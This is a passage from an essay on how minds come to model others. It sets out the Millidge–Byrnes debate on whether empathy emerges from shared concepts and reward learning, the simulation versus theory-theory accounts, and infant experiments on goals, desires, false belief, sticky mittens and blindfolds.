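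Millidge considers his theory very similar to both simulation theory and the perception-action model. He adds that evolution did not have to design the link between self and other as a special ability, because a world model that compresses its data well should have some neurons that respond to reaching no matter who reaches, just as it has neurons that respond to a cup no matter where it stands. Neuroscientists call a cell a mirror neuron if it responds both to an animal's own action and to the same action by another. Millidge predicts that artificial networks will develop similar units if they learn without labels in environments with several agents.

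### From a shared concept to a shared reward

So far, the shared concept only helps the learner predict Anna. Millidge next argues that it may also make the learner care what happens to her.

The brain receives a small number of simple reward signals, for example from food and pain, but its world model can be in an enormous number of states. It cannot try every state to find out how rewarding each one is, so it learns a reward model, which predicts the reward from the state of the world model and can also evaluate plans the learner has only imagined. The reward model learns from the learner's own rewards. But if "I burn my hand" and "Anna burns her hand" share most of their representation, it may predict something bad in both cases. Millidge calls this "proto-empathy". The prediction about Anna is a mistake about the learner's own reward, and it could arise even in a learner whose rewards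 are purely selfish.

The mistake should be larger when the other person resembles the learner more closely. Millidge sees support for this in findings that people empathise more with members of their own group and with species closely related to humans. These findings are weak evidence for his mechanism, because evolution could have produced the same pattern by favouring animals that help their relatives.

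Steven Byrnes argues in *Against empathy-by-default* that learning would soon correct the mistake. He compares tofu with feta, which looks similar. Adults who like tofu do not automatically like feta, because they have tasted both and formed separate opinions. Eating tofu and watching a friend eat it are also similar in some ways, but only eating it brings taste and a full stomach. The reward model should learn this difference just as it learns the difference between the two foods.

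Suppose that drinking coffee gives the learner a reward of 1, and that at first its reward model predicts 0.6 when Anna drinks some. No reward arrives. With a learning rate of 0.2, the learner removes a fifth of the error, so the prediction falls to 0.48. After n corrections it is

0.6 × 0.8ⁿ,

which is about 0.2 after five corrections and 0.06 after ten.

This calculation assumes that the learner can lower its prediction for Anna's coffee without affecting its prediction for its own. A very crude reward model could not do this. Suppose the model can only add one number for "coffee" to another for "me", and that it meets three situations equally often: the learner drinks coffee and gets a reward of 1, the learner goes without and gets 0, and Anna drinks coffee and the learner gets 0. No two numbers fit all three situations. The choice with the smallest squared error is ⅓ for each, so the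 model predicts ⅔ for the learner's own coffee and ⅓ for Anna's, however long it trains. If the model has a third number for the combination "my coffee", it can fit all three situations exactly and the spillover disappears.

Whether spillover lasts therefore depends on how finely the reward model can distinguish situations. Byrnes thinks the brain's reward model can do this very finely. A world model has to separate "I eat tofu" from "Ahmed eats tofu" anyway, because the learner should chew in only one case. In the discussion below his essay, he guesses that the brain uses something like 10,000 times as many neurons to judge whether a thought is good or bad as to judge whether to cringe. He accepts that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but he doesn't expect the effect to last even five minutes.

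Learning does not remove the overlap in meaning because the overlap causes no errors. For example, tofu is soft no matter who eats it, and pain makes a person pull their hand away, whether that person is oneself or Anna. Since Millidge and Byrnes both accept this overlap, their dispute is mainly about whether a learner cares.

One commenter on Millidge's essay doubted how much people rely on this overlap to understand each other. Many people with social anxiety expect others to judge them harshly, though they wouldn't judge anyone else that way. If they predicted other people's reactions only from their own, they should expect to be forgiven. A simulation theorist could reply that anxious people are imagining someone harsher than themselves, but to do that they need to know something about what harsh people are like.

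Byrnes had raised his objection earlier, in the discussion of the same essay. He asked why adults still wince when they see someone punched in the stomach, if learning corrects the spillover. Millidge replied that people do lose much of their empathy with experience, and that other mechanisms may preserve the response in some cases. For example, another part of the brain could check whether the person in pain is a friend or an enemy, then add its own punishment or reward. Sympathy and schadenfreude would then both be built from the original signal. Byrnes agreed that a special mechanism could prevent the correction but found this answer "a bit vague", and he has since tried to work out what the mechanism might be.

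### How an innate drive could recognise another person's feelings

Byrnes starts from what he calls the symbol grounding problem, which is how innate drives can respond to concepts the brain has learned. He divides the brain into a part that learns, including the cortex, and a part with innate circuits, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The innate part contains drives such as hunger and, Byrnes thinks, social drives such as the desire to be liked. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics seems to imply that the listener is stupid. The remark ought to affect the listener's desire to be liked. But the listener learned everything they know about Rita, politics and insults during their lifetime, and the brain stores this knowledge as unlabelled patterns of activity, so the genes cannot specify in advance which pattern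 will mean "Rita thinks I'm stupid".

Learning alone does not solve the problem, because the brain can learn which patterns should trigger the drive only if it receives a signal when it is right. Nerves provide that signal for the listener's own pain, but none carries a signal of Rita's contempt to the listener's hypothalamus. Similarly, a learner might predict Anna perfectly using a concept of her frustration, even though its innate drives had no way to detect that concept.

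In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes that the brain reads other people's feelings with a predictor that it trained on its own feelings. For example, someone who sees a colleague who looks stressed would recognize the stress with a predictor trained on their own stress.

1. Innate detectors for things like faces and voices turn on a signal that the person is thinking of another human. Through learning, the same signal also comes on when the person only imagines someone.
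2. The signal briefly draws attention away from the person's own bodily sensations. The person's concepts for feelings then settle on whatever fits the rest of their thoughts, which are about Zoe, so the concept of stress becomes active.
3. A predictor passes this on to the innate part of the brain. It learned what the concept means from the person's own stress, which the innate part can detect directly.
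4. Because the signal from the first step is on, the innate part treats the stress as Zoe's.

The predictor learns only while the person is paying attention to their own bodily sensations. Its learning rate is zero while they are thinking about Zoe, so a prediction of 0.6 is still 0.6 after ten encounters. This could prevent the response from being corrected in the way Byrnes describes in his argument against Millidge.

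The brain can still learn what Zoe's presence means for the person. If she is a tyrannical boss, a second predictor, which works from what the person sees, learns that talking to her is likely to be stressful. The first predictor responds to how Zoe seems to feel, and the second to how the person is about to feel.

The person's reaction then depends on another innate signal, which classes Zoe as a friend or an enemy. If she is a friend, her pleasure feels good to the person and her displeasure feels bad. If she is an enemy, the effects reverse and the person feels spite, so the same concept of stress can lead to kindness or cruelty.

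Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, but he considers the specific social circuits much more speculative and can mostly only guess where they are in the brain. He also thinks that even "simulation" may be too strong a word for the second step, since the person may just have learned to associate Zoe's expression with stress. A theory theorist could accept that. Support for the reuse claim comes from the predictor, which interprets Zoe's stress using what it learned from the person's own stress.

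Byrnes's proposal suggests a reason for reuse other than saving storage. Innate drives could not respond to an entirely separate concept of Zoe's stress, even though it could predict her behaviour equally well. So caring about someone might require reuse even if predicting their behaviour does not. A learner that only predicts, like the kitchen camera, has no such drives and therefore lacks this reason for reuse. The mechanism also applies only to feelings. It would not help someone work out whether Zoe can see the moon from where she is standing, because the innate part of the brain has no signal for seeing the moon.

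### When another person's happiness pays

The correction from 0.6 to 0.06 assumes that the learner gains nothing when Anna enjoys her coffee, but people in a family or team often gain from one another's happiness. *Sharing Positive Affective States Amongst Rodents* (Michon, Packheiser and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that rodents can perceive and share each other's positive states and prefer actions that promote them. It argues that selfish benefits may have helped these tendencies persist through evolution.

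Yi Zhang and Leor Hackel studied how such a link forms in adults. They presented early results in a 2023 poster, *Learning Empathy Via Pavlovian Conditioning*, and published the full study, *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior*, in *Psychological Science*. The full study consisted of four online experiments with 1,500 people in the United States.

Wachtel's *How the Brain Learns to Care* describes an experiment in which participants watched a cartoon character go through everyday events, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bike. A number on the screen then rose or fell to show what the participant had won or lost. Participants won when the character was happy in the congruent condition and lost when the character was happy in the incongruent condition.

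Afterwards, participants saw the character in new scenes that brought no reward. Those who had experienced the congruent pairing reported more empathy for the character. They also worked harder to earn rewards while looking at the character's positive emotions. In the last experiment, participants chose gift cards for the character, and they sometimes lost points if they chose the card the character preferred. Participants who had learned to associate the character's happiness with reward were more likely to choose that card anyway, or hesitated longer before choosing another. Wachtel calls the effect "subtle but meaningful".

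Because the effect carried over to new scenes, participants seem to have attached the reward to the character's happiness and not just to dogs or bikes. This fits the idea that people have a general concept of another person's happiness and can learn to value it. But the participants were adults who already had the concept, so the experiments cannot show how they acquired it or whether it began as a concept of their own happiness. Comparing the two conditions also cannot show by itself whether the congruent pairing increased empathy or the incongruent one reduced it.

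The results are compatible with Byrnes's view that consequences shape how people value the states of others, and they show why learning would not always reduce that value to zero. But Byrnes doubts that such learning explains lasting kindness. He expects people who are kind only because it benefits them to stop being kind when the benefits end, just as people drop other childhood habits when their circumstances change. The effect in these experiments persisted in unrewarded scenes, but only a much longer test could show whether it would last through years in which the other person's happiness brings no benefit.

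### Understanding oneself through others

The learner may instead build its model of itself from its concept of others. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that people know their own thoughts by turning their ability to read other minds on themselves. On this view, someone who notices that they have slammed a door and spoken sharply may conclude that they are angry with their flatmate, much as an observer would. They have more evidence than the observer, including their inner speech and mental images, but they still have to interpret it. They do this so quickly that it feels like direct knowledge. Carruthers points out that people often give confident but false explanations of their own choices, which would be surprising if they could observe their reasons directly.

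His view is more plausible for some mental states than for others. He accepts that people have direct access to their sensations, so they don't have to infer from their own behaviour that their hand hurts. A learner might therefore understand Anna's pain through its own, but learn what deciding and believing are mainly by interpreting other people.

However, Carruthers's view doesn't support the emergence claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks everyday psychology comes from an innate theory of mind that all humans share. If he is right, humans apply the concept to themselves through mindreading, but they didn't acquire it just by learning to predict.

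In a 1956 thought experiment, Wilfrid Sellars imagined ancestors of ours who describe only behaviour. One of them, Jones, then explains what people do by supposing that they have inner episodes resembling speech, and his people later learn to apply this theory to themselves. The thought experiment shows that a concept of thought could start as a way to explain other people's public behaviour and only later become a concept of one's own mind.

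The neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposes that people use the same mechanism to model themselves and others. A brain constantly selects some information to process more deeply, which he calls attention, and it can control attention better if it has a simplified model of it. In his attention schema theory, this model leads people to describe themselves as aware of things. The same mechanism lets them attribute awareness to others, for example to see that Anna has noticed the open tin. The theory is mainly about awareness, so it does not explain how people learn that Anna prefers coffee to tea. But it shows that one mechanism could produce models of both oneself and others without either model being copied from the other.

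A language model plausibly learns about other people's emotions before it has a model of itself. In its initial training it predicts text by many people, and the word "I" may refer to a grieving widow on one page and a football commentator on the next. The model has to predict what these people will say and do when they are afraid or in love. Developers usually wait until after this stage to train it to answer in a particular role, such as a helpful assistant. If the model then needs a concept of the assistant's frustration, by the duplication argument it would probably adapt its existing concept of people's frustration.

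In the discussion of his essay, Millidge suggests that whether an advanced AI sees itself as similar to humans will depend on how its data depict AI and perhaps on how developers train it. A model might form a general concept of whoever is speaking during its initial training and later apply it to itself. Researchers can investigate this by comparing how the model represents the emotions of different speakers.

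### What each view predicts

Suppose a tea smells sweet but tastes bitter. A learner tries it, then sees Anna about to take her first sip. Simulation theory predicts that the learner will expect her to grimace, but so does theory theory, because the learner has evidence that the tea is bitter. To distinguish the theories, an experiment needs a second learner who finds out that the tea is bitter by watching someone else drink it. If both know this equally well but the first anticipates Anna's reaction better, its own experience has contributed something extra, as simulation theory predicts. Experiments that give infants a new firsthand experience need a similar comparison.

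The two views also differ about learners that have never had a certain kind of experience. If people understand pain mainly by simulating it, someone who has never felt pain should find it hard to judge when others are in pain and how much it hurts. If theory theory is right, that person could catch up by watching others and listening to what they say. On a mixed view, they should do well in familiar cases, such as burns and broken bones, and worse in cases they have rarely heard about.

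If Carruthers is right, someone who has great difficulty understanding other people's beliefs should also have difficulty knowing their own, even if they can report pain normally. A simulation theorist who thinks people know their own minds by introspection can expect this person's self-knowledge to be intact. Graziano's theory predicts that damage to the shared mechanism will disturb both a person's own awareness and their ability to recognise what others are aware of.

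If an artificial agent is rewarded only for what happens to itself, Millidge expects it to place some value on similar events in the lives of others, especially agents that resemble it. Byrnes expects this value to fall towards zero as the agent learns that those events bring it no reward, unless its designers add a mechanism that stops this learning from lowering the value. Researchers could test these predictions by measuring the value repeatedly during training, and by varying how well the reward model distinguishes the agent's own experiences from those of others.

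Once a learner uses the same concept for itself and others, a change to that concept should affect how it understands both, whichever it applied the concept to first. Evidence about the order therefore has to come from earlier in learning. With a language model, researchers can look for a concept of human frustration before developers have given the model the role of an assistant. If the model already has the concept and later uses it to describe the assistant, then it applied the concept to others first and reused it for itself.

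## Experiments on when children attribute goals, desires and emotions

Infants start to make sense of other people before they can talk, so psychologists have to infer infants' expectations from their behavior. Infants generally look longer at events that surprise them, and toddlers can hand things over when someone asks. From about three, children can answer questions about a story. Researchers have used these methods to estimate when children first understand other people's goals, preferences unlike their own, and hidden feelings.

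### Goals

In Amanda Woodward's reaching experiment (1998), nine-month-olds watched an actor reach for one of two toys, for example a ball on the right rather than a bear on the left. The actor repeated the reach until the infants lost interest, and then the toys changed places behind a curtain. In one test the actor reached left for the ball, and in the other she reached right again and grasped the bear. The reach for the ball looked more different from the earlier reaches, because her arm took a new path. But the infants looked longer when she took the bear, as if they had expected her to go for the ball.

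Six-month-olds did the same, and five-month-olds showed a weaker pattern. Woo (2023) reports in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* that three-month-olds, who can't yet reach for things themselves, fail the test.

The pattern disappeared when Woodward replaced the actor's arm with a rod of about the same size, or with a mechanical claw that grasped the toy. Infants also connect the goal with a particular person. *How Do Infants Experience Caregiving?* (Thomas, Steele and colleagues, 2025) reports that infants are not surprised when someone new reaches for the bear.

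One variation suggests that infants do more than associate an agent with an object. Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon (2005) showed infants of five and a half months a box that moved by itself. The infants looked longer when the box switched to a different object, but only if it had earlier had a choice between the two. If they had just associated the box with the first object, they should also have looked longer when that object had been the only one available.

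Inverse planning explains the difference. Suppose that someone who prefers the ball takes it nine times out of ten, while someone with no preference takes it half the time. Six reaches in a row for the ball are then 1.8⁶ ≈ 34 times as likely from the person who prefers it as from the person with no preference. If the ball is the only toy, both people would take it every time, so the reaches are no evidence of a preference.

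Infants may understand goals without attributing desires. György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed that infants relate an action to its result and to the obstacles in the way, and need not think about the agent's mind. For example, eight-month-olds who have watched a cartoon character jump over a barrier expect it to stop jumping once the barrier is gone. To expect this, they have to know where the character is heading and which route is efficient, but they don't have to think that it wants anything.

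The evidence on goals is the most secure in this research. Thomas and colleagues count many dozens of experiments like Woodward's. Critics worry that the infants might just look longer at whatever is visually new. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 76 published and unpublished studies and concluded that infants respond to both visual novelty and unexpected meaning.

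Toddlers also look ahead to where someone is going. Lucie Zimmer describes two studies, each run by several laboratories, in which children aged 18 to 27 months did this while watching a game of hide-and-seek. The starting points and destinations varied between trials, so the children couldn't succeed just by learning a path.

### Desires that differ from the child's own

An infant who expects an actor to reach for the ball may not prefer either toy. In *Early Reasoning About Desires*, Repacholi and Gopnik (1997) tested whether children understand that another person can want something the child dislikes. They gave toddlers a choice of crackers and raw broccoli, and over 90% preferred the crackers. The experimenter then tasted both foods, looking delighted by one and disgusted by the other. She held her hand midway between the two bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?"

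The experiment included 81 children of about 14 months and 78 of about 18 months. The experimenter showed half of them that she liked crackers and the other half that she liked broccoli. When she had shown that she liked broccoli, 69% of the 18-month-olds who responded gave her broccoli, compared with one of the eight 14-month-olds who responded. The younger children mostly gave her crackers regardless of which food she had shown she liked.

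The evidence that children understand differing desires at 18 months is weaker than the common summary suggests. Among the 14-month-olds, 68% offered no food, so the finding that they projected their own taste onto the experimenter depends on very few children. In the older group, 18 of the 26 who responded correctly gave her broccoli, when guessing would have produced about 13. Of the children in that group over about 18¼ months, 92% chose correctly, but only half of the younger ones did, which is no better than guessing.

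Toddlers may also pass the test without a concept of desire. *The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking* describes the objection that they only need to notice that the experimenter and broccoli "go together". Repacholi and Gopnik considered a similar possibility, that the children gave her broccoli to make her smile again. They replied that the toddlers found her disgust more entertaining than her pleasure, and that wanting to see her smile doesn't explain why younger children didn't do the same.

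The two desires in the broccoli test also don't conflict, since the experimenter can have the broccoli while the child keeps the crackers. Researchers disagree about what passing this kind of test shows (Schuenemann, 2022). Some argue that children understand that desires are subjective before they understand that beliefs are. Others argue that children come to understand both together, which would mean that toddlers who pass the broccoli test don't yet have the full concept.

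Looking-time experiments suggest that children understand some of this earlier. In *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?*, Liu and Sun (2018) showed 13-month-olds in China an actor who preferred an object of one shape to an object of another. When both objects changed colour, the infants still expected her to prefer the same shape, but they did not expect this of a new actor. The infants had therefore linked the preference to one person and applied it to similar objects, which takes more than pairing her with one particular object. The experiment does not show whether they could attribute a preference opposed to their own.

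Older children can take another person's preferences into account. In *Understanding others' preferences*, children aged five and over from three societies competed with someone for food. If the competitor liked the same food as the child, the child typically settled for another food that the competitor couldn't reach. Otherwise, the child went for their own favourite. The competitors showed no emotion while eating, so the children couldn't have relied on a link between a food and a smile. The same study found no evidence of this ability in four species of great ape.

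The age at which it begins is less certain. *Probing the depth of infants' theory of mind* gave 18-month-olds pairs of tests, one based on looking and the other on helping, that should measure the same concept, such as intention or desire. Children who did well on one test of a concept were not especially likely to do well on the other. The tests may have measured different abilities, or may have been too unreliable to reveal a shared one.

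### Emotions and what causes them

Infants use other people's emotional expressions to guide their actions before they show much sign of understanding emotions. In an experiment by James Sorce and colleagues (1985), infants at the edge of an apparent drop stayed back if their caregiver looked afraid or angry, and were more likely to cross if the caregiver looked happy. But an infant could do this by treating a frightened face as a sign of danger, without knowing what the caregiver feels or why.

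A better test of the concept is whether infants expect an emotion to fit its cause. Amy Skerry and Elizabeth Spelke (2014) showed infants in the second half of their first year an animated character that reached its goal or failed to, and then reacted happily or unhappily. The infants looked longer at an unhappy reaction after a success than after a failure. Success and failure depend on what the character was trying to do, so the infants had to connect the reaction with a goal, not just a movement. But they may have expected only that bad reactions follow bad outcomes, without distinguishing frustration from sadness or fear.

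By the end of their third year, children can make such predictions in words. Repacholi and Gopnik describe a study by Henry Wellman and Jacqueline Woolley (1990) with children who were on average two years and ten months old. The children heard what a character wanted and predicted that he would be happy if he got it and unhappy if he didn't.

Wellman and David Liu (2004) then tested whether children master the parts of theory of mind in a regular order. They gave 75 children, aged from nearly three to six and a half, seven short tasks with toy figures and pictures. Five of the tasks formed a scale, meaning that most children who passed a later task also passed all the earlier ones.

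| Step | The story | The question |
|---|---|---|
| Differing desires | The child prefers one snack, and a man prefers the other | Which snack will he choose? |
| Differing beliefs | The child thinks a cat is in one place, and a girl thinks it is in another | Where will she look? |
| Knowledge and ignorance | The child has seen what is in a drawer, and a girl has not | Does she know what is in it? |
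| False belief | A plaster box contains a toy pig, and a boy has never looked inside | What does he think is in it? |
| Hidden emotion | A boy is upset by a mean joke but doesn't want the others to notice | How does he really feel, and how does he try to look? |

In another of the seven tasks, a character is given a box of his favourite cereal that contains rocks. To predict that he will be happy until he opens it, children need to consider what he believes as well as what he wants. They found this harder than predicting choices from desires. Children therefore seem to connect feelings first with whether people get what they want and later with what people believe, and only then to distinguish what people feel from what they show.

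The hidden-emotion task is the most demanding test of whether children treat emotion as a latent variable. A child who thinks that being sad just means looking sad will fail, because the right answer is that the boy feels worse than he tries to look. However, children also have to keep track of the insult and the boy's wish to hide his feelings, so some may fail because they lose track of a fairly complicated story.

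Researchers have tested some parts of the emotion concept much more than others. According to the *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children*, 107 articles used tests of hidden emotion, but only four tested whether children understand that people may have different feelings about the same event. The second kind of test matters here because it would show whether a child can attribute to someone an emotion that the child would not feel.

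### False belief

Attributing beliefs is a separate and harder part of theory of mind. *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* (Apperly, Devine and Butterfill, 2026) describes the classic test. Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out. Most people over four or five say Maxi will look in the blue cupboard. Younger children tend to point to where the chocolate really is.

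In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that much younger children succeeded at a version of the test that required no speech. In their study, 15-month-olds watched a woman hide a toy, which then moved while she couldn't see it. They looked longer if she searched where the toy actually was than if she searched where she had left it. Gabriella Airenti (2015) describes the puzzle of why three-year-olds fail the spoken test if infants already understand false beliefs.

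Later attempts to repeat the infant findings have often failed. *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands* (Powell, Hobbs and colleagues, 2017) confirmed that two-year-olds are sensitive to another person's ignorance. But 18-month-olds in its looking-time tests seemed to have no clear expectation about what a person with a false belief would do.

Victoria Southgate and colleagues (2007) reported another well-known result, that two-year-olds look in advance to the place where a mistaken person will search. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to repeat it in samples of 48 and 78 children. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, worked with two of the original researchers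 and tested 160 children. Only about half of the children looked to the right place even when they didn't have to consider a false belief, so the method may have been a poor test of any prediction.

Baillargeon, Buttelmann and Southgate responded that many of the failed replications had used different procedures, and that some children may have lacked interest or attention. A large collaboration called ManyBabies 2 therefore designed a new test and began with the simpler distinction between knowledge and ignorance. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 521 toddlers and 703 adults. Adults anticipated what an informed character would do, but showed no such anticipation when the character was ignorant. Toddlers did not make the expected distinction. Zimmer adds that they looked even more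 strongly towards the same location when the character was ignorant than when the character was informed. She thinks a flaw in the films, such as a difference in timing, is a plausible explanation, because other studies have found that children of this age notice what people know.

Infants may also treat beliefs differently from goals. In *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* (Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois, 2020), 16-month-olds attributed one person's belief to a new person who had no reason to hold it. By nine months, infants don't make this mistake about goals and preferences. A child can therefore represent what someone wants, at least in a simple way, before representing what they believe.

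### Innate structure or learning

Core-knowledge theorists argue that infants understand goals so early because evolution has given them some of the necessary structure. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) review many reports that children in their first two years reason about other people's actions. In *Innateness in Mind*, Carruthers defines "innate" as "unlearned" but accepts that children learn a great deal about minds. He asks whether they do so with general methods, which would work equally well for other subjects, or with a mechanism that already contains some information about minds. As evidence for such a mechanism, he looks for an ability that would have helped our ancestors, appears in all human societies, and emerges early with little opportunity to learn it.

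Learning theorists reply that infants have had plenty of opportunity to learn. At eight to ten waking hours a day, a five-month-old has been awake for 1,200 to 1,500 hours, much of that time with people who reach for bottles, cups and toys. An 18-month-old has had several times as much experience.

Repacholi and Gopnik's explanation of the broccoli results is that toddlers notice people wanting different things and eventually conclude that tastes differ. *The Child as Econometrician* develops this into a rational model of learning. A simple calculation shows how such a change could happen. Suppose a toddler considers two hypotheses:

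- Everyone has the same tastes, and people make a choice that goes against them 10% of the time.
- People have their own tastes, and they choose what the toddler would choose half the time.

Suppose the toddler initially thinks the first hypothesis is 20 times more likely, and that three out of every ten choices the toddler sees go against their own taste. Each set of ten choices then changes the odds by a factor of

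0.5¹⁰ / (0.1³ × 0.9⁷) ≈ 2.04

in favour of the second hypothesis. The toddler starts to prefer it after about 42 choices, without any change in how they learn.

The broccoli results are consistent with gradual change of this kind but don't establish it, because each child made only one relevant choice. Most children chose wrongly at 14 months, half chose correctly at the start of the nineteenth month, and nearly all did a little later. The 50% success rate could mean that every child was unsure, or that half the children had suddenly understood and the rest had not. Only repeated tests of the same children could distinguish these possibilities.

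Differences between cultures are further evidence of learning. When Wellman and his colleagues gave the scale to children in Beijing, most understood that a person can be ignorant of something before they understood that people can have different beliefs, the reverse of the American order. Ameneh Shahaeian and colleagues later found the same order in Iran. A common explanation is that Chinese and Iranian parents talk more about what a child knows, while American parents talk more about what different people think. Deaf children who gain access to language late also pass the later steps at older ages.

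These findings are evidence against the idea that the whole sequence unfolds on a fixed schedule, but the starting point could still be innate, since children in all three countries understood differing desires first. In *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, Westra (2016) proposes a nativist account in which social and linguistic experience affects when children pass. Children may already have the concept of belief but need practice in conversation to understand what the experimenter is asking. That could explain a delay in passing false-belief tests better than it explains a change in the order in which children pass two tasks with very similar wording.

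### What the age of onset can show

The age at which children first pass a test depends on what they started with, how much relevant experience they have had, and how hard the test is. In the calculation about tastes, a toddler who began with even odds would need far fewer observations than one who began at 20 to 1. But if the second toddler met more people, both might pass at the same age.

The age at which children first pass a test does not prove whether an ability is innate or learned. Puberty, for example, arrives late but is not learned. Carruthers accepts that it is currently extremely hard to separate knowledge that children learn from knowledge that matures, especially when maturation depends on experience. Children who have an ability can also fail because of how the test is designed. Apperly and colleagues argue that research has concentrated too much on when concepts first appear,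 and too little on how people then use them to work out what someone is thinking.

The age at which children start to attribute goals and desires limits how much experience they could have needed to do so. If five-month-olds attribute goals, they can do it without language and without being taught what people want. About 80% of the 18-month-olds in the broccoli study had not begun to say words such as "want", and having such a word made no difference to their success. They don't seem to have needed to say these words, though they may have understood them.

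That is consistent with the emergence claim, but infants do not learn by prediction alone. Hunger gives them a reason beyond reducing prediction error to track what people are about to do, since a parent's approaching hand may bring milk. A toddler who hands over the right food may also be rewarded with a smile. Any innate tendency to watch faces and hands would affect which data children learn from, even if that tendency included no concept of a goal.

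Teaching becomes harder to rule out as children get older. Parents tell them that their sister is sad or that Grandpa doesn't like cheese, and may teach them to look pleased with a disappointing present. A five-year-old who understands that people can hide their emotions could have learned this by predicting people or from what their parents told them. The earliest abilities are the least likely to come from teaching, but also the hardest to distinguish from innate structure. Testing younger infants would further reduce the role of teaching, but it would not remove inherited biases or the rewards of being fed and comforted.

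## Experiments on whether infants understand others through their own experience

If infants understand other people through concepts they already use for themselves, as simulation theory holds, a new experience of their own should change what they expect others to do. Psychologists have tested this by helping infants pick up toys before they can normally reach for them, and by holding cloths in front of the infants' eyes. Other studies measure whether toddlers recognise themselves in a mirror and how they treat someone in distress.

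### Sticky mittens

Three-month-olds aren't yet good at reaching for things, and they fail Woodward's test, in which an actor reaches for one of two toys. In *Action experience alters 3-month-old infants’ perception of others’ actions*, Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) gave 30 infants of this age mittens with Velcro on the palms, and covered a small ball and a teddy bear with matching Velcro so that a clumsy swipe could pick them up. Half of the infants played with the toys for 200 seconds before they watched the actor, who wore a similar mitten, and the other half played afterwards.

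Among the 15 infants who had played first, 11 looked longer, as older infants do, when the actor switched to the other toy than when she reached to a new place for the same toy. Only four of the 15 who had watched first did so. A difference this large would occur by chance alone about 2.7% of the time. If one of the 11 had instead looked longer at the reach to the new place, that figure would have been about 6.6%, above the usual 5% limit, so this first result needed repeating.

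Among the infants who had played first, those who had spent more time touching a toy with the mittens while looking at it did better (a correlation of 0.57). Time spent only looking at the toys made no clear difference. This suggests that acting on the toys mattered, but the infants also saw things being picked up with the mittens, and they may only have learned to associate the mittens with the toys. If so, watching someone else use the mittens should help just as much.

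The evidence is mixed. Szilvia Biro and Alan Leslie (2007) showed infants a rod with a Velcro tip that touched and lifted toys, and found much the same effect. They concluded that an infant's own action has no special status. Sarah Gerson and Amanda Woodward (2014) compared infants who used the mittens with infants who watched someone else for the same amount of time, and found an advantage for those who used them. But the advantage disappeared when the actor reached for toys that the infants had not trained with, so the infants had learned something narrower than a general concept of a goal.

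In their review *The sticky mittens paradigm*, van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020) counted six independent studies in which the training affected how infants perceived other people's actions. In one, four-month-olds who had used the mittens saw a hand reaching towards an object and showed a brain response that normally appears at five or six months. In another series of experiments, trained infants could tell an efficient reach from a needlessly roundabout one. Shari Liu and colleagues later showed that untrained infants can do this too, although the effect was larger after training. The mittens may therefore strengthen an expectation that infants already have.

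It is less clear that the mittens teach infants to reach. Van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022), in *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study*, gave 96 three-month-olds two weeks of daily training with mittens, two weeks of watching, or no training, and found that the mittens did not improve reaching. This weakens the case that infants understand reaching because they have learned to do it. The training might instead work by drawing their attention to hands and toys. But infants could also learn from it what reaching achieves without getting better at reaching.

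### Blindfolds

An infant's mittened hand looks like the actor's, so infants could apply what they learned to any hand that looks the same. In *Self-Experience as a Mechanism for Learning About Others*, Meltzoff and Brooks (2008) avoided this problem by teaching infants about blindfolds. Infants can't see their own faces, so they couldn't match a blindfolded adult's appearance to their own.

At 12 months, infants look where a blindfolded adult turns her head, as if she could see. They don't do this when her eyes are closed. Meltzoff and Brooks suggest this may be because infants know from experience that closing their eyes stops them from seeing, but have no such experience with blindfolds.

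They gave it to some of 96 infants, in three groups of 32. For two of the groups, an experimenter spent about seven minutes repeatedly holding a cloth between the infant's eyes and a toy. The cloth was opaque for one group and had a window cut in it for the other. The third group only played with a cloth lying on the table. The experimenter then pulled an opaque blindfold over her eyes and turned towards one of two objects, four times in all. Infants scored 1 each time they looked first at the same object, −1 if they looked first at the other and 0 if they looked at neither. The average total was 0.12 after the opaque cloth, 0.69 after the windowed one and 0.56 for the third group.

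The windowed cloth controls for the possibility that seven minutes of having a cloth raised in front of their faces bored the infants or put them off the cloth. Both groups played the same game for the same length of time and differed only in whether they could see the toy. A simpler explanation remains, which is that infants who had learned that toys vanish when a cloth appears may have stopped looking for them, without thinking about what the adult could see.

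The second experiment makes that explanation less likely. It tested 72 infants aged 18 months, when infants have normally stopped following a blindfolded adult's gaze. Some played with a trick cloth made of fine mesh, which looked opaque on the table but which they could see through when it was held up. These infants tended to look where the adult turned, with an average score of 1.04, compared with 0.12 after a truly opaque cloth and 0.33 without either experience. If they had only learned to expect toys behind cloths, they should have looked towards both objects equally often and averaged zero.

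The trick cloth also rules out the explanation that infants relied on a rule learned from watching other people. An 18-month-old may have noticed that people with covered eyes don't react to things. But the blindfolded adult looked the same to all three groups, so that rule would have led every group to the same prediction. Heyes's goggles test, which apes have passed and dogs have failed, uses the same logic. The differences are modest, though. Even a score of 1.04 means only about one more correct look than incorrect looks in four trials.

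Atsushi Senju and colleagues (2011) extended the method to belief. Their 36 infants, also 18 months old, first played with either opaque blindfolds or trick ones they could see through. They then watched the same film, in which a puppet put a toy in the left-hand of two boxes, an actor put on a blindfold, and the puppet took the toy away. When the actor removed the blindfold, 14 of the 18 infants who had played with opaque blindfolds looked first at the window through which she would reach for the left-hand box, compared with six of the 18 who had played with trick ones.

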